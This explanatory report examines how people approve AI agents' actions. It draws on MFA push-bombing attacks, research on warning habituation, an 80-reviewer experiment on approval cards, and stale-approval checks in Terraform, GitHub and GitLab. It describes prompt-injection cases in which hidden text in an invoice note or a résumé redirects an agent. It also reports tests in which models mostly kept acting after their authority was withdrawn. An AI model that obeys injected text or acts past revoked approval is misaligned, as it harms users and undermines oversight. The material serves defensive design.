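All of these figures come from programming agents, where one developer gives the agent a task, follows its work and answers its requests. An approver in a Slack channel may not have set the task or followed the work, and may lack the technical knowledge to judge the request. For example, an approval card for deploying version 1.2.3 can reach someone who was in a meeting when the work began and hasn't seen the code. Anthropic decided against relying on people to judge commands in Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work, because it can't expect Cowork's typical user to read them.

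Channels could also make approvals more careful. A team's agent might post five requests in a day, whereas a busy programmer may answer dozens or hundreds. Colleagues can also see the decision, which might discourage a thoughtless click. But in a channel of 30 members, each may assume that somebody else has checked the details. Nobody appears to have published acceptance or catch rates for approvals in shared channels that would show which of these effects is stronger.

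A team could check whether people in its own channel read requests carefully before approving them. Its software already has the time it posted each request and the name of the person who answered, so it can also record how long each answer took. A four-second approval of a long command is a bad sign whatever the overall acceptance rate. The team could also occasionally post a test request that can't run anything and that any attentive approver should refuse, then count how many people approve it.

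## Login prompts on phones: flooding and number matching

Anthropic's testers each saw a single dangerous request, but an attacker who can trigger requests can keep sending them until somebody accepts. Attackers have done this for years with one-tap login prompts on phones. Login providers responded by changing the prompts, and some of those changes would work for AI agents too.

### How a stolen password becomes a flood

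Many companies use multi-factor authentication (MFA) for logins. In a common version, the user enters a password, then taps "Approve" on a prompt that the login service sends to an app on their phone. *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* (2022), a fact sheet from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, explains that the service sends a prompt whenever anyone enters the correct password, so a thief who has the password can trigger hundreds of prompts in a short time. The user may approve one by accident, to stop the prompts, or because it seems to come from their own login. CISA calls this attack "MFA fatigue" or "push bombing".

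A tap on the prompt shows only that somebody is holding the owner's phone, and the service did not check whether that person had also started the login.

Uber suffered such an attack in September 2022. According to Uber's *Security update* (2022), posted during the investigation, the attacker probably bought a contractor's password on the dark web after malware had infected the contractor's personal device. The attacker then tried repeatedly to log in. Each attempt sent the contractor an approval request, which kept the attacker out at first, but the contractor eventually accepted one.

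The attacker used that account to reach several other employees' accounts and gain elevated permissions in tools including G-Suite and Slack. They posted a message to a company-wide Slack channel, made some internal sites display a graphic image, and apparently downloaded Slack messages and information from an invoice-management tool. Uber found no sign that they had changed its code or reached the systems behind its apps or its databases of sensitive user information. The company took internal tools offline, made employees log in again and began tightening its MFA rules.

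Uber gives neither the number of requests nor the contractor's reason for accepting one, so annoyance is only one possible explanation. Accepting a single request was enough to let the attacker in, even though the contractor had not accepted the earlier ones. The attacker also got into Slack, where some companies now approve agents' actions.

### A few prompts are usually enough

Weinert, then Microsoft's director of identity security, reports in *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks* (2022) that about 1% of users accept a simple approval request on the first try. That share is small, but Microsoft saw roughly 6,000 flooding attempts a day between June 2022 and July 2023, according to IT Brew's *Push notification attacks are up but so is MFA adoption* (2024).

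Cisco Talos' *How are attackers trying to bypass MFA* describes 15,000 attacks that Duo, Cisco's login product, recorded between June 2023 and May 2024. Users accepted 5% of them. Most users who accepted had received between one and five requests, and very few had received 20 to 50. The attacks peaked between 8 and 9 a.m. on the US East Coast, when many people are logging in anyway.

If people accept each request with probability p, and each answer is independent of the last, the chance that they accept at least one of n requests is:

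`1 − (1 − p)^n`

If p is 1%, the chance that someone accepts at least one of five requests is 4.9%, close to Duo's 5%. The match may be a coincidence, since the figures come from different companies and answers are unlikely to be fully independent. But it suggests that attackers don't need to wear anybody down. An attacker who sent a single prompt to each of 100 people whose passwords had been stolen would have a 63% chance that at least one accepts. Cisco Talos also concludes that attackers send a few prompts to one person, then move on to the next.

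### Number matching, step by step

Number matching ties the tap on the phone to the screen where the login began:

1. Someone enters a username and password on the login page.
2. The login page displays a number, and the service sends a prompt to the owner's phone.
3. The owner reads the number on the login page and types it into the app.
4. The service completes the login only if the two numbers match.

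If a thief started the login, the number is on the thief's screen, so the owner doesn't know what to type. Sending more prompts doesn't help the thief, because each login attempt has its own number.

Typing the number matters. A public comment by Carpenter (2024) quotes a draft of the US government's login standard, which rejected a similar method in which people compare two codes and then press "approve", because they might approve without comparing them.

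Weinert reports that number matching and prompts showing the app and approximate location of the login attempt together eliminated flooding attacks in Microsoft's studies of live customer environments. Microsoft was testing its own product. Weinert gives no counts, so it isn't clear how much number matching achieved on its own.

Since 8 May 2023, Microsoft has required number matching for all push notifications in its Authenticator app, and users can't opt out, according to Microsoft's *How number matching works in multifactor authentication push notifications for Authenticator*. Users can't log in with an outdated version of the app. Some older Windows servers kept showing "Approve" and "Deny", and so kept the old weakness, until administrators updated them.

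CISA recommended number matching in October 2022, but only as an interim measure for organizations that could not yet adopt phishing-resistant login methods. It also advised security teams to investigate refused prompts, because a prompt the account owner didn't trigger can mean someone else has the password.

### What attackers did next

Flooding still occurred in 14% of the social engineering incidents (attacks that work by deceiving people) in Verizon's 2025 figures, according to DomainTools, a security company. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2025) links the high count to a couple of large state-sponsored campaigns. In a separate set of security logs from Microsoft 365 accounts, the most common way around MFA was to steal a token, the piece of data that keeps someone logged in after a successful login. Token theft made up 31% of those attacks and requires no new approval.

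Okta's *Phishing kits adapt to the script of callers* (2026) describes other attackers who phone users, pose as IT support, and talk them through a fake login page while logging in to the real one. When the real page shows a number, the caller tells the user to enter it, and the service accepts the login because the numbers match. Number matching fails here because it relies on the number staying on the screen where the login began, and the caller can pass it on by phone. Criminals now sell the tools for this to one another. Diallo (2026), in *Behind the scenes of a vishing operation*, describes a console that lets its buyers launch a new campaign in minutes.

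Passkeys resist this kind of call. A passkey is a secret key, usually stored on the user's device, that the device uses only for the genuine site's address. The user has no number to read out or type in, and a fake site can't obtain a response that works on the real one. Okta, which sells a phishing-resistant login method, recommends passkeys as well. CISA was already urging organizations to adopt phishing-resistant methods in 2022.

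By April 2026, some callers were targeting passkey registration. *Vishing actors target Entra passkey enrollment* (Bordjiba, 2026) describes a group that persuades people they must register a new passkey. While the user clicks through convincing but meaningless pages, the attacker apparently tries to add their own passkey to the user's Microsoft account. Okta hadn't directly observed a compromised Microsoft account, but it had seen the group target companies in healthcare, aviation and other industries. The weak point is the check on who may add a passkey. Okta recommends limiting such changes by device and network, and notifying users of every one.

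Fraudulent registration of devices for MFA rose by 178% from 2024 to 2025, according to Cisco Talos figures reported in Help Net Security's *32% of top-exploited vulnerabilities are over a decade old*. Administrators registered the device in 77% of these cases, and users themselves did so in 12%. Cisco Talos' *Phishing and MFA exploitation* attributes much of the rise to phone calls that trick administrators into adding a device. The approver list of a team that approves agent actions in chat has a similar weakness, because an attacker who gets an account added to it, perhaps by phoning whoever maintains it, can approve actions without flooding anyone with prompts.

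Attackers now also use flooding to set up impersonation. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) describes attackers who sign people up for spam until their inboxes overflow, then message them on Microsoft Teams, posing as a help desk that can fix the problem. The victim then gives the supposed helper access to their computer. An approver whose channel is full of an agent's requests could be just as grateful for help from an attacker posing as a colleague.

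### What a matching number would prove about an agent

Microsoft makes one exception to number matching. When someone signs in to a Microsoft mobile app such as Outlook or Teams on the phone that also runs Authenticator, they can answer "Yes" or "No" without typing a number. Microsoft says this adds no risk because the prompt appears only on the device that started the login. The number proves that the approver is at the session that started the request, so it adds nothing when the prompt appears only on that device.

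An agent's request often has no such session. An agent that starts work when an email arrives may ask for approval at three in the morning, when nobody is at a screen. The deployment agent in the 30-member Slack channel may have received its task hours before it posts its card. If the card says "type 47 to approve", all 30 members can see the number, and so can anyone who has taken over one of their accounts. Typing it proves little more than that the person saw the card. Having to type the number might interrupt a reflexive click, but people can learn to copy two digits without reading the rest.

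Number matching would carry over better to a developer who starts an agent in a terminal and receives its approval requests on a phone. The terminal could display a number, generated by software outside the model, and the developer would type it on the phone. This would stop the developer from approving a request from somebody else's agent, but not from approving a harmful command from their own, because the number only identifies the session.

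Number matching would also get in the way of independent review. A second person is useful partly because they did not start the work, but that also means they won't be at the session where the number appears. The developer would have to send them the number, and the reviewer would get used to typing numbers other people give them, which is the habit Okta's callers exploit.

Approving an agent's action is also harder than approving a login. Account owners know whether they have just tried to log in, but deciding whether to deploy version 1.2.3 takes judgement, and being at the right screen isn't enough to make that decision.

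### Limits on who can ask, and how often

Anyone who can message an agent might be able to flood its approvers with requests, without a stolen password. Hostile text in a document the agent reads might do the same, and a faulty agent can do it unprompted by retrying an action that nobody has approved. The agent's software can limit repeated requests in all three cases without identifying the cause.

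A rate limit caps the number of requests in a given period. Authsignal, which sells login software, argues in its post *Push authentication best practices and why number matching alone is not enough* that many services put the limit in the wrong place. They restrict notifications but let an attacker keep creating login requests, which the user still sees. A chat approval system would make the same mistake if it silenced alerts while new cards with working buttons piled up in the channel. Once it reaches the limit, the software should instead stop creating requests, and the actions that need approval should stay blocked.

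Agents need this more than login services do in one respect, because an approval request in Slack may have to stay open for hours until the right person is free. Duo's login prompts expire after 60 seconds, which is practical because a genuine user is waiting at the login page. An approver in Slack could arrive on Monday morning to twenty unanswered requests and would be unlikely to read each one.

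The Duo figures suggest that the limit has to be low. A limit of 20 requests would have changed little in those attacks, since most people who accepted did so within five. A limit of two or three unanswered requests per task would be stricter, but it would delay an agent with several legitimate questions. The software should count requests separately for each person who gives the agent work, or one person could use up the limit and block everyone else's urgent requests.

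A strict limit on requests protects much less if people usually accept the first dangerous one. At the rate Anthropic's testers accepted planted commands, 86% of attacks would succeed with a limit of one request and about 98% with a limit of two. A rate limit helps most when people already refuse most bad requests, as they do with login prompts.

Merging duplicate requests works better for agents than for logins. Two login attempts may come from two different people, so one tap should never approve both. If an agent requests the same deployment five times, the software can show one card with a count of the requests. It must merge only requests that match exactly, including the contents of any files involved. One approval must also run the action only once, which matters if the action is a payment. Merging won't stop a flood in which each request differs slightly, so the software also needs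 a rate limit.

Evidence from login attacks gives some support for locking out a requester after repeated refusals. Universities were very poor targets for repeated-prompt attacks in 2025, and Cisco Talos lists lockouts and limits on login attempts among the likely reasons. For accounts that still use simple prompts, Weinert recommends automatically requiring a password change when a suspicious login isn't approved. The stolen password then stops working, so the prompts end.

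An agent has no single password to change, so the software has to decide what to suspend. Suspending the whole agent is safest, but it would let one hostile colleague halt the team's work by provoking a few refusals. Suspending only the task and the person who set it does less damage. But if hostile text in a document caused the refused requests, the agent may read the same text again in its next task, so somebody should check what it had read before it asked for approval.

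Refusing an agent's action is also weaker evidence of an attack than refusing a login prompt. An approver may refuse a deployment only because it is Friday afternoon. One refusal should therefore stop the agent from asking again for that action during the task, unless a person reopens the request. Several refusals of different actions would be a better reason to suspend the whole task.

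## An experiment with 80 reviewers: what the request must show

Rate limits and merging duplicates reduce the number of approval requests, but an approver still has to judge the rest from what the message shows. Researchers studied this problem in consent dialogs, app permissions and browser warnings long before AI agents began asking for permission.

### Habituation before AI agents

Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept?*, tested variations of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more the dialog looked like a software licence agreement, the more blindly users accepted it. Polite wording and buttons that presented the choice as voluntary made them less likely to consent, although findings in social psychology had suggested the opposite. Böhme and Köpsell suggest that licence agreements, which people must accept before they can use a program, had already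 habituated users to this kind of screen. If so, approvers may already be habituated by years of clicking through other dialogs when they see an agent's first request, as Anthropic's testers perhaps were.

For *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 users online and observed another 25 in a laboratory. At the time, Android listed an app's permissions on the last page before installation, after the user had pressed "Download". In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions while installing an app. Only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed. Getting users to pay attention to permissions would not ensure that they understood them.

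Still, people don't ignore every warning. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, recorded responses to more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked through 9% to 23% of the warnings about malicious sites. They clicked through 33% of certificate warnings, which appear when the browser can't confirm a site's identity, in Firefox and 70.2% in Chrome. Wang and colleagues, who compare agent approvals to these warnings, write that users click through more than 90% of certificate warnings without reading them. Some laboratory studies found rates that high, but for older browsers. In one later laboratory study, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory setting had influenced them to click through.

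Chrome users bypassed warnings about malicious sites more often than Firefox users did, even though bypassing took two clicks in Chrome and one in Firefox. A second "Are you sure?" button on an approval card would therefore probably achieve little. Users opened the "Help me understand" link on only 1.6% of Chrome's certificate warnings, so a fact that should change the decision has to be on the card itself.

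Chrome users accepted the most common type of certificate error most often (81.8%) and fastest, which Akhawe and Felt interpret as fatigue. Firefox users accepted all the main types at similar rates, probably because Firefox's first warning didn't state the type. If Chrome users had accepted the common error more often only because it appeared on less important sites, Firefox users should also have accepted it much more readily than the other types.

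These studies measured single decisions or short sessions, so they couldn't follow habituation as it developed. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, found that activity in the brain's visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time people saw the same warning. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, scanned participants' brains and tracked their eye movements on each day of a working week. Attention to the warnings partly recovered overnight but still fell over the week.

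In a second experiment, the team watched how people responded to permission warnings as they installed apps on their phones over three weeks. The participants heeded the warnings much less by the end. The decline was slower for those whose warnings kept changing in appearance, for example with an added symbol, a red background or a shaking window. *Paying Attention to Notifications* (BYU Marriott School of Business, 2018) reports that such changes led people to heed warnings 20% more of the time.

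An earlier experiment that Vance and colleagues summarize is closer to what happens in a busy approval channel. Users saw a rapid run of identical dialogs, and when the text changed, only 14% noticed immediately. Approvers face much the same situation when an agent posts ten harmless cards and then a dangerous one with the same layout.

### A permitted step in a forbidden task

Even an alert approver can make the wrong decision if the request leaves out important information. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in one supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. The agent later asks for permission to send `report.csv` to the auditor.

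Nothing in this request looks wrong. The agent is allowed to send email, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file has an ordinary name. The request is forbidden only because of what the agent put in the file several steps earlier and what the user said at the start. Binding the approval to the exact file and recipient wouldn't help, because the agent would send the same email that was approved.

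Hossain and colleagues tested four ways of presenting such requests. The first gave a short description of the action. The second showed the exact inputs of the tool call, such as the file and the recipient. The third added the user's original instruction and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the log but organized them around the effect of the pending action. For the invoices, it showed the statement "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows" directly above the buttons and highlighted the log entries that supported it, which the reviewer could open. It didn't label the request a violation, so the reviewer still had to compare the effect with the instruction.

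The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each version. Everyone made 12 decisions, 6 on harmless requests and 6 on unsafe ones, 960 in total. The requests concerned email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing. Some violations were visible in the request itself, such as a forbidden recipient, and others depended on earlier steps.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision | Workload score |
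|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 16.3 seconds | 27.3 |
| Exact inputs | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 23.4 seconds | 31.6 |
| Inputs, original instruction and log | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 38.6 seconds | 44.3 |
| Same facts, organized by effect | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 33.2 seconds | 43.0 |

The workload score comes from a standard questionnaire, and a higher score means that people found the task more demanding.

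### How much the study supports

People who saw more information approved fewer unsafe requests. Between the plainest version of the request and the fullest, refusals of unsafe requests rose from 54 to 91, while refusals of harmless ones rose only from 10 to 17. But the median decision took about twice as long with the last two versions as with the first.

It is much less certain that organizing the facts helped. Reviewers who saw the organized version approved 10 fewer unsafe requests than those with the log. After adjusting for differences between people and between requests, Hossain and colleagues estimate the reduction at 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. The data are consistent with anything from a large improvement to a slight worsening. With only 20 people per version, the study could detect only large effects. The 31-point difference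 between the first and last versions is large enough that an interval of similar width would still exclude zero.

Reviewers were also about five seconds faster with the organized version than with the log, though the interval for that difference nearly reaches zero. The organized version didn't help with violations that ran through several intermediate steps, where reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each version. A single sentence may not be enough to explain how data passed from one file to another and then to a third.

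Half of the requests in this study were unsafe, and the volunteers knew their job was to review them. Even with the plainest version, they approved 55% of the unsafe requests, compared with 86% for Anthropic's testers, who came across one dangerous command during other work. The rates in the table are therefore probably better than a real team would achieve, and the ranking of the four versions is more useful than the rates.

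A session of 12 decisions in about 20 minutes is also too short to show habituation over weeks. The phone experiment suggests that people would gradually stop reading even a well-designed card, but nobody has measured how quickly that happens with agent approvals. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare.

When violations are rare, most refusals fall on harmless requests, as with Claude Code's auto mode. If 10 of 1,000 requests were unsafe and reviewers did as well as they did with the fullest version, they would stop about 8 unsafe requests and refuse about 140 harmless ones. A team that had to redo that much work would probably soon loosen its rules.

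In the experiment, the statements about effects were always correct. In a real system, software has to infer them from a record of which files the agent reads and what it writes from them. Hossain and colleagues tested their software for this separately on 120 unsafe actions. It detected 107, missed 7 and reported insufficient evidence for the other 6. Of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, it detected 69 when it could observe all of the agent's activity and 51 when it could observe only some. If the software misses a violation, the card shows a reassuring description of the effect, which may be worse than showing none.

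The same software can also block actions without asking anybody. In tests with two agents, it cut the runs that ended in an unauthorized effect from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one agent and from 58 to 7 out of 120 for the other. Each agent completed four fewer harmless tasks. Blocking clear violations in code and asking people only about uncertain cases seems a better use of their attention.

### Faster and surer, but not more accurate

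A clearer presentation can also mislead. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on how users check the work of an agent that operates a web browser. In the last study, participants judged whether the agent's answers to questions were correct, using either its ordinary step-by-step record or a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions and linked each one to the relevant step.

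Participants took an average of 230 seconds to correctly reject a wrong answer with the new display and 271 with the old one. Their overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, a difference of two answers out of 48. Confidence changed more, rising from an average of 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale among people who accepted a wrong answer.

The green check marks are the likely cause. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues marked a requirement as met whenever the agent's own record indicated that it was, even if the agent had got it wrong. Participants also justified their mistakes by pointing out that the agent's plan looked reasonable. This is a stronger argument against letting an agent write its own approval message than the risk of deliberate deception. An honest but mistaken agent will produce a tidy list of completed checks, which will make people more confident in the mistake.

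Programmers trust passing tests in a similar way. In the laboratory study *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six programming tasks each with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests didn't detect, and the instructions said that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants caught the hidden defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, so review time is a better warning sign than confidence.

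Dissanayake and colleagues also measured how often participants caught a hidden defect after a task in which the tests visibly failed. Participants caught it in 12 of 24 cases when it was in the very next task, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain, but it suggests that a team shouldn't rely on a past incident to keep its approvers careful.

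Showing people their own mistakes may work better. Participants caught hidden defects in 51% of cases after they saw how their solutions to the first three tasks had done, up from 28%, though practice could explain some of the increase. A team that posts occasional test requests in its channel could tell approvers afterwards which ones they missed.

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether warnings help people notice that an attacker has manipulated their agent. The 303 participants did everyday and professional tasks with an agent that had already been manipulated. In one task, hidden text in a résumé changed the agent's ranking of job candidates. Afterwards, participants were asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, and both "yes" and "unsure" counted as noticing. With a single notice at the start, 8.6% noticed, compared with 20.0% with a reminder beside every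 response and 25.0% with an alert that interrupted the task. The paper gives two different sets of group sizes, so the order of these figures is more reliable than their exact values.

The alerts helped most where checking was easy. When the task was writing a cover letter, the share of people who noticed the attack rose from 6% with the notice to 40% with the alert. In a travel-booking task that required comparing itineraries, it rose only from 8% to 15%. Many of the people who still missed the attack said they trusted the agent more afterwards, because they took the alerts as a sign that the system was well protected. An alert can appear only if software already suspects something, so these results probably overstate how well alerts would work against an attack nobody anticipated.

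The 2026 studies had different results on whether expertise helps. In Li and colleagues' experiment, technical professionals noticed slightly fewer attacks than other participants. In the programming study, advanced programmers caught 57% of the hidden defects and beginners 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. The difference in tasks may explain the results, because skill in Python helps people find a fault in a Python program but doesn't help them much in noticing that somebody has manipulated the agent. It probably makes sense to choose approvers who know the service well and to rely on other safeguards to detect manipulated agents.

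### A poor and a better request to deploy version 1.2.3

Suppose the deployment agent writes its own message in the team's Slack channel:

> Deploy v1.2.3? All tests passed and the release looks ready.
>
> [Approve] [Deny]

An approver learns the version number and the agent's opinion. Now suppose that Tom, who set the task, had ruled out database changes that week, and that the agent had nevertheless added one to the package on Monday afternoon. As with the invoices, the request itself looks fine, since the agent is allowed to deploy this version of this service. A better message would look like this:

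> Deploy billing service 1.2.3 to the live system, replacing 1.2.2
>
> Task from Tom, Monday 14:05: "Release 1.2.3 when it's ready. No database changes this week."
>
> Tests: 212 passed. None of them ran the database change.
>
> Undo: returning to 1.2.2 takes about five minutes but does not restore deleted data.
>
> Effect: deploying 1.2.3 will delete the old address column from the live customer database. The agent added this change on Monday at 15:20 (view change).
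>
> [Deploy 1.2.3] [Refuse]

As in Sabic's sample, ordinary code should fill in the first line from the waiting call. It should also copy Tom's words from his original message. The quotation is particularly useful in a shared channel, where the approver may never have seen the instruction. An agent summarizing the instruction could easily shorten it to "Release 1.2.3" and lose the restriction.

The line describing the action's effect is the hardest to produce. For a deployment, software can compare the new package with the running version and list the differences, which is easier than following data through an agent's files. If the comparison fails, the card should show the effect as unknown. If it finds a database change and a fixed rule forbids those that week, the software should block the deployment without asking for approval. The approver is needed when the rule exists only in Tom's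 message or when it is unclear whether a change counts as a database change.

The effect belongs directly above the buttons because people look there last before they click. A doubtful approver can use the link to check the change, but so few people opened such links in browsers that the card has to make sense without it. The line about tests gives the number of tests and names what they left out, because reviewers tend to treat passing tests as proof that everything works. None of these studies tested a line about undoing the action, but it seems worth including because an approver can decide more quickly when a mistake would take five minutes to reverse.

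If every card has the same five lines, approvers will get used to them as well. The software could use a different layout for the few requests that delete data or can't be undone, and keep routine cards short. Changing the layout at random might also hold people's attention longer, as it did with phone warnings, but it would make the cards harder to scan.

Reviewers in the 80-person study also took about 17 seconds longer per decision with the fullest version of the message than with the plainest one. That adds less than a minute and a half a day for a channel that receives five requests, but almost half an hour for a developer who answers 100, which few people would keep up.

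## Infrastructure plans, code reviews and agent tasks: approvals given before conditions changed

When the software posted the improved card on Monday afternoon, it correctly listed version 1.2.3 as replacing 1.2.2. Suppose a colleague deploys 1.2.4 overnight, as in the first example, and an approver presses the button 23 hours after the card was posted. Every check on the click and the package passes, and the deployment removes the urgent fix in 1.2.4.

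Binding can't prevent this, because the action hasn't changed. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a proposed design for connecting agents to business software, saves the complete tool call when it asks for approval and restores it afterwards, so that no input can change in the meantime. Here it would deploy the approved version even though that version should no longer go out. The design also lets the agent work on other tasks while it waits, which saves time, but the agent may then change the conditions its request depends on.

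In this example, the delay comes between the request and the click, so the approver decides on old information. A good decision can also go out of date after the click, for instance if the deployment has to wait for a second approver or a quiet hour.

Unless the developer sets a limit, Chat SDK can keep an approval request open for days, even if the program that posted it restarts. With the sample code's 24-hour limit, the button in this example would have kept working for another hour.

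### How waiting raises the risk

Suppose relevant changes arrive at random, at an average rate r. Divide a wait of length t into n short slices. The chance of a change in any one slice is about r × t / n, so the chance of getting through all of them without a change is (1 − r × t / n)^n. As the slices get shorter, this approaches e^(−r × t), where e is about 2.718. Therefore:

`chance of at least one change = 1 − e^(−r × t)`

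| Wait | One relevant change every two hours | One relevant change every two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 4% | 0.02% |
| 1 hour | 39% | 0.3% |
| 3 hours | 78% | 0.9% |
| 23 hours | over 99.9% | 6.6% |

Both rates are illustrative, not measured. Real changes also cluster in working hours rather than arriving at random, and urgent fixes tend to follow recent releases. But the table shows why a single time limit suits some requests badly. A three-hour wait is far too long for a busy shared service but almost harmless for one that changes twice a month.

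### Terraform: refusing an old plan

Terraform, a HashiCorp tool, creates and changes servers, databases and networks to match a written configuration. It first produces a plan listing what it will create, update or destroy. According to HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan*, a team can save the plan, review it and apply it later, even on another machine. Terraform then makes only the listed changes, without asking for confirmation. If nobody supplies a saved plan, Terraform makes a new one and asks before acting.

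A saved Terraform plan may be days old by the time somebody applies it, so Terraform checks it against its state, the file in which it records the infrastructure it manages. In a reply to kansberry's forum thread, *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, apparentlymart explains the check. The state has a serial number, which increases whenever Terraform saves a changed version, and a "lineage", which identifies the series of versions it belongs to. Terraform copies both into the plan. When somebody applies the plan, Terraform fetches the latest state and checks that both values match exactly. If the serial number differs, Terraform reports that the saved plan is stale and makes no changes.

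Terraform's test is simple and predictable because it doesn't check whether a change matters, but this also means it rejects plans that are still good. If a colleague updates an unrelated server recorded in the same state, the serial number rises and the plan becomes unusable. Terraform then gives the reviewer little help with the second review. In *Showing what has changed on stale plan*, a user with a plan a couple of days old asks what has changed since. Terraform can't compare two plans directly, so the suggested workaround is to print both as text and compare the output.

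The check also misses changes made outside Terraform. If somebody resizes a database by hand in the cloud provider's control panel, Terraform's record and its serial number stay the same. A fresh plan would show the difference. *"terraform apply refresh-only" message after Upgrade from 0.15.1 to 1.0.11* quotes the warning "Objects have changed outside of Terraform", which is followed by a note that the new plan may undo those changes.

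Terraform's state doesn't record why the team wanted a change. If a plan would delete an unused server and a customer starts using it the day after the review, the server's entry in the state doesn't change, so Terraform will still delete it.

### GitHub: dismissing an old review

On GitHub, a programmer proposes changes in a pull request, and colleagues review it before anyone merges it into the main version. GitHub's *About protected branches* describes an optional setting that dismisses stale approvals. GitHub records the diff, the added and removed lines, at the moment of approval. If the diff later changes, for example because the author adds code or someone merges a related pull request into the main version, GitHub dismisses the approval and blocks the merge until someone approves again.

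Since GitHub's *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023), a review also goes stale if the merge base changes. The merge base is the most recent point in the code's history that the proposal and the main version have in common. GitHub usually keeps the approval if the new merge base introduces no new changes.

This ties the approval to the proposal, but GitHub doesn't dismiss the approval just because the surrounding code has changed. For example, a pull request might add a call to a pricing function, and a week later somebody changes that function to return euros instead of dollars. The edits are in different files, so they don't conflict and the diff stays the same. The approval remains valid, and the merged program charges customers the wrong amount.

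GitHub covers part of this gap with automated tests. Under a "strict" setting, a pull request must include the latest version of the main branch before anyone can merge it, so the tests run on the combined code. GitHub (2016) said this catches incompatible changes that cause no merge conflict, but made it optional because the additional test runs were a burden on busy teams. GitHub now also offers a merge queue, which tests each pull request together with the latest main branch and the pull requests ahead of it. Neither feature requires the reviewer to look again, so they catch a problem only if a test covers it.

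Dismissing approvals also takes up reviewers' time. In February 2022, Michael Marshall told other developers of the messaging software Apache Pulsar that a new setting was discarding every approval whenever an author added code. Marshall had expected it to affect only rewritten proposals and suggested returning to the old setting, and another developer, Penghui, agreed. As a compromise for complex proposals that need many reviews, GitHub can keep older approvals but require one from somebody other than the person who made the latest change. GitHub still considers dismissal safer for teams worried that somebody might slip unreviewed code into an approved proposal.

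### An older version over a newer one

GitLab, another service for hosting and deploying code, has a setting for almost exactly the 1.2.3 problem. According to GitLab's *Deployment safety*, "Prevent outdated deployment jobs" makes a deployment fail if it is older than the latest one. For deployments that a person starts by hand, GitLab disables the "Run" button. With this setting on, nobody could have started Monday's deployment of 1.2.3 on Tuesday.

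An agent could still bypass the check accidentally. GitLab determines a deployment's age by when its job started, not when the code was written. Its documented way to return to an old version deliberately is to start a new run with the old code. If the approval in Slack starts a new run of 1.2.3, GitLab will probably treat it as the newest deployment and allow it. To prevent this, the agent would need to prepare the run on Monday and have the approval release it, or the software would need to compare the versions itself.

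A check like this also needs regular testing. In *"Prevent outdated deployment jobs" is broken for manual jobs*, a GitLab 17.11 user reports that people could start older deployments by hand even with the setting enabled.

A check can become outdated before the action it allowed takes place, as happened in an AWS outage in October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes software that updates the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database service. Several copies of a program apply lists of addresses, and each checks only once, before it starts, that its list is newer than the last one applied. One copy was unusually delayed, and meanwhile another applied a much newer list and began deleting old ones. The delayed copy, still relying on its original check, then replaced the new list with its old one, which the clean-up deleted. This left DynamoDB's main address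 in the region pointing to no servers. Customers had trouble reaching the service for almost three hours, and other services were affected into the next afternoon.

No person approved anything in this case, but the fault is the one in the deployment example. AWS had the right check and ran it too early. For version 1.2.3, a safer sequence would be:

1. When the software posts the card, it records that the running version is 1.2.2.
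2. After the click, it locks the live system against other deployments. GitLab has a setting that allows only one at a time.
3. It reads the running version again.
4. If that is still 1.2.2, it deploys 1.2.3. If not, it stops and reports the difference.
5. It releases the lock.

Without the lock, somebody could deploy 1.2.4 between the third step and the fourth.

### Agents that act on old information

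Agent software often leaves these checks to the developer. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, found that LangChain and the OpenHands SDK, two toolkits for building agents, run an approved call without rechecking the approval or any outside facts. The paper also covers 17 security advisories from three agent products, for vulnerabilities that have since been fixed. In 12, the approval didn't cover what the agent did. In the other 5, the approval stayed in force after something it depended on had changed, such as a rewritten script or a stricter policy.

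Models don't reliably check whether an approval still holds. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, the instructions stated when the agent had authority to act, and it could lose that authority during the task. When nothing alerted them to the change, all five models mostly went ahead, even when they had a tool that would have revealed it. A timely notice prevented nearly all unauthorized actions by the GPT, Fable and Sonnet models, but fewer by Qwen and Gemma. So it is worth telling an agent that an approval has lapsed, but the service that carries out the action should also refuse it.

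Santos-Grueiro tested coding agents whose permission to publish to a live system had been withdrawn. The service accepted all 12 attempts to publish when it checked only that the code was unchanged, and none when it also checked the permission.

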